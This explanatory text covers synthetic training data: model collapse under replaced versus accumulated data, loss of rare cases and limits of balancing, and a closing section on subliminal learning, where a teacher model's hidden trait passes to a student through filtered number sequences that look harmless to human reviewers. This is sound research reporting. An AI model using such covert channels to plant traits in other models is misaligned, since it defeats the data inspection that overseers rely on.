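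Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers rarely throw away their old data. They trained chains of small language models on children's stories, with each model generating stories to train the next. The models steadily got worse when each new batch replaced the previous stories, but did as well as the first model or better when the researchers kept the original stories and added each batch to them. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain this difference, because replacing everything with an equally large synthetic dataset still made the models worse, though more slowly.

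They also proved why in a simple statistical setting. If each dataset replaces the last, the error from noise grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large. If the data accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, so its errors matter much less. The limit on the error then grows as

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This comes to 1.55 after ten generations and never reaches 1.65, no matter how long the chain continues.

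Model collapse is a poor argument against a hospital generating synthetic records once and training a model on them, because collapse develops over repeated rounds of training on generated data. The danger grows if the hospital deletes the original records and generates next year's records from this year's synthetic ones. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep real data or collect more, and justify doing so under data minimization rules. Keeping the old records still wouldn't add traits that none of the original patients had.

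Later research mostly supports this but is less reassuring about how much real data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that training only on synthetic data makes collapse inevitable, while a high enough share of real data keeps models stable. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models, which many image generators use, kept drifting further from the real data even when a tenth of the data in each training round was fresh. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

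The most pessimistic result, cited in *Context Collapse* (2026), is a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who use "collapse" to mean error that grows without limit. A model can stop improving without collapsing in that sense, though this is still a problem for its developer.

Checking synthetic data also helps. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates many candidate questions, picks those that target the current model's weaknesses, and has a strong labeler supply verified answers. Each round starts again from the same base model and trains on all the verified data so far. This suits subjects like mathematics, where someone can establish the right answer. An invented patient's record is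 harder to verify, and its plausibility is a poor guide to its usefulness. When Zhao and colleagues had a language model grade rewritten records, its privacy grades closely tracked actual leakage, but the records it graded highest for quality tended to produce less capable models.

Some developers already train models almost entirely on synthetic text. In November 2025 the French company Pleias released Baguettotron, a 321-million-parameter model trained on about 200 billion tokens. Other models generated this text from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles on important subjects, turning them into exercises, questions and worked answers. Pleias reported that Baguettotron beat most models of its size on tests that don't involve coding, though many of those models had trained on far more text. The 50,000 articles are under 1% of English Wikipedia, so the model had little chance to learn about obscure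 subjects. Baguettotron is good evidence that a small general model doesn't need to train directly on anyone's social media posts, but it is much weaker evidence about large models, which can store many more rare facts.

### Rare cases and balanced datasets

Rare features can become less common in a model's output even when developers keep the real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained chains of image models on photographs of faces. When they added each model's images to the real photographs, later models still generated both men and women but seemed to stop generating glasses and other accessories. A generator's average score depends mostly on common cases, so training does little to preserve details that few people share.

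Careful rewriting can remove rare cases because they might identify someone. One invented patient in the study by Zhao and colleagues was a 29-year-old woman with heart disease who had had bypass surgery. GPT-5.5, told to replace anything that might identify her, changed her age to 42 and her surgery to a less invasive procedure. In another example, the rewriter replaced an invented drug with imatinib, a leukemia drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. Both rewrites protect the patient, but a model trained on many records like these would learn too little about heart disease in young women and something false about imatinib. The study measured how well models predicted typical records, so its results would barely reflect these problems.

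A generator that copies its data faithfully doesn't solve the problem either, because it also copies any bias and underrepresentation in the data (*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, 2026).

Developers can respond by generating extra rare cases. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) describes a standard method, SMOTE, which places new cases between similar real ones. From two patients aged 30 and 40 with heart rates of 100 and 120, it might create one aged 35 with a heart rate of 110. If 20 of a hospital's 100,000 patients have a rare disease, a model can ignore them with almost no increase in its average error. Adding 1,000 synthetic patients with the disease makes that increase about 50 times as large, which can restore the group's weight in training.

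Synthetic data can't restore information that nobody collected. Suppose a hospital has records of only 20 sepsis patients, and 6 of them, or 30%, had no fever when their sepsis began. With so few patients, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. A generator trained on these records might produce 1,000 patients, 300 of them without fever. An analyst who treated these as real would conclude that the true share was between 27% and 33%, although the evidence still comes from only 20 people.

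*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. If the smallest group still has a reasonable number of real records, a generator can represent the group well enough for the added synthetic records to make a model fairer. If the group is tiny, the generator's errors carry over into the model and can cancel the benefit. In the paper's experiments, balancing methods performed worse as the imbalance became extreme. This limits how far regulators can require synthetic data for the groups that need help most.

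New information has to come from more real people or from reliable knowledge about the group. Even a small, well-chosen sample can help a lot. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* describes a method that uses a small unbiased dataset to correct a generator trained on a large biased one. Relying on outside knowledge is riskier. Cofone and colleagues discuss a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down applicants whose résumés showed they were women. Amazon might have added artificial résumés from successful women, but it had few real ones to learn from. It would have had to assume what they looked like, and a wrong assumption could have introduced a new bias.

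### Subliminal learning

Synthetic data can also carry traits of the model that generated them. Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the experiment:

1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. They ask it for something unrelated, such as continuing a series of numbers.
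3. They fine-tune a "student" model on its answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait.

The student model often shares the teacher model's preference for an animal, even though its training data consist of numbers and the researchers filtered out any reference to the animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up related traits that the teacher wasn't given.

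Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same starting model, but not when they had started from different random parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The preference slightly shifts which numbers the teacher produces, in a way that depends on the accidental details of its internal structure. A student with the same structure can match those numbers most easily by adopting the same preference. Training a different model on the same numbers would not produce a preference for cats.

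More recent work has found the condition to be less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number sequences and compared them with control students whose numbers came from an unbiased model. They counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
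|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is much weaker. Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5–36% in another.

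The models were small and the preferences harmless, and heavy training on numbers made the students worse at ordinary language. The finding still matters for anyone who replaces personal data with generated text, because a person reading the text may find nothing wrong with it. The hospital can reduce the risk by using a generator unrelated to the model it wants to train. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, a small Qwen model rewrote the records for another Qwen model, though they weren't studying traits. An unrelated generator may not be enough, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text, and synthetic patient notes are text of this kind. The hospital would have to test how the finished model behaves as well as inspect the data.
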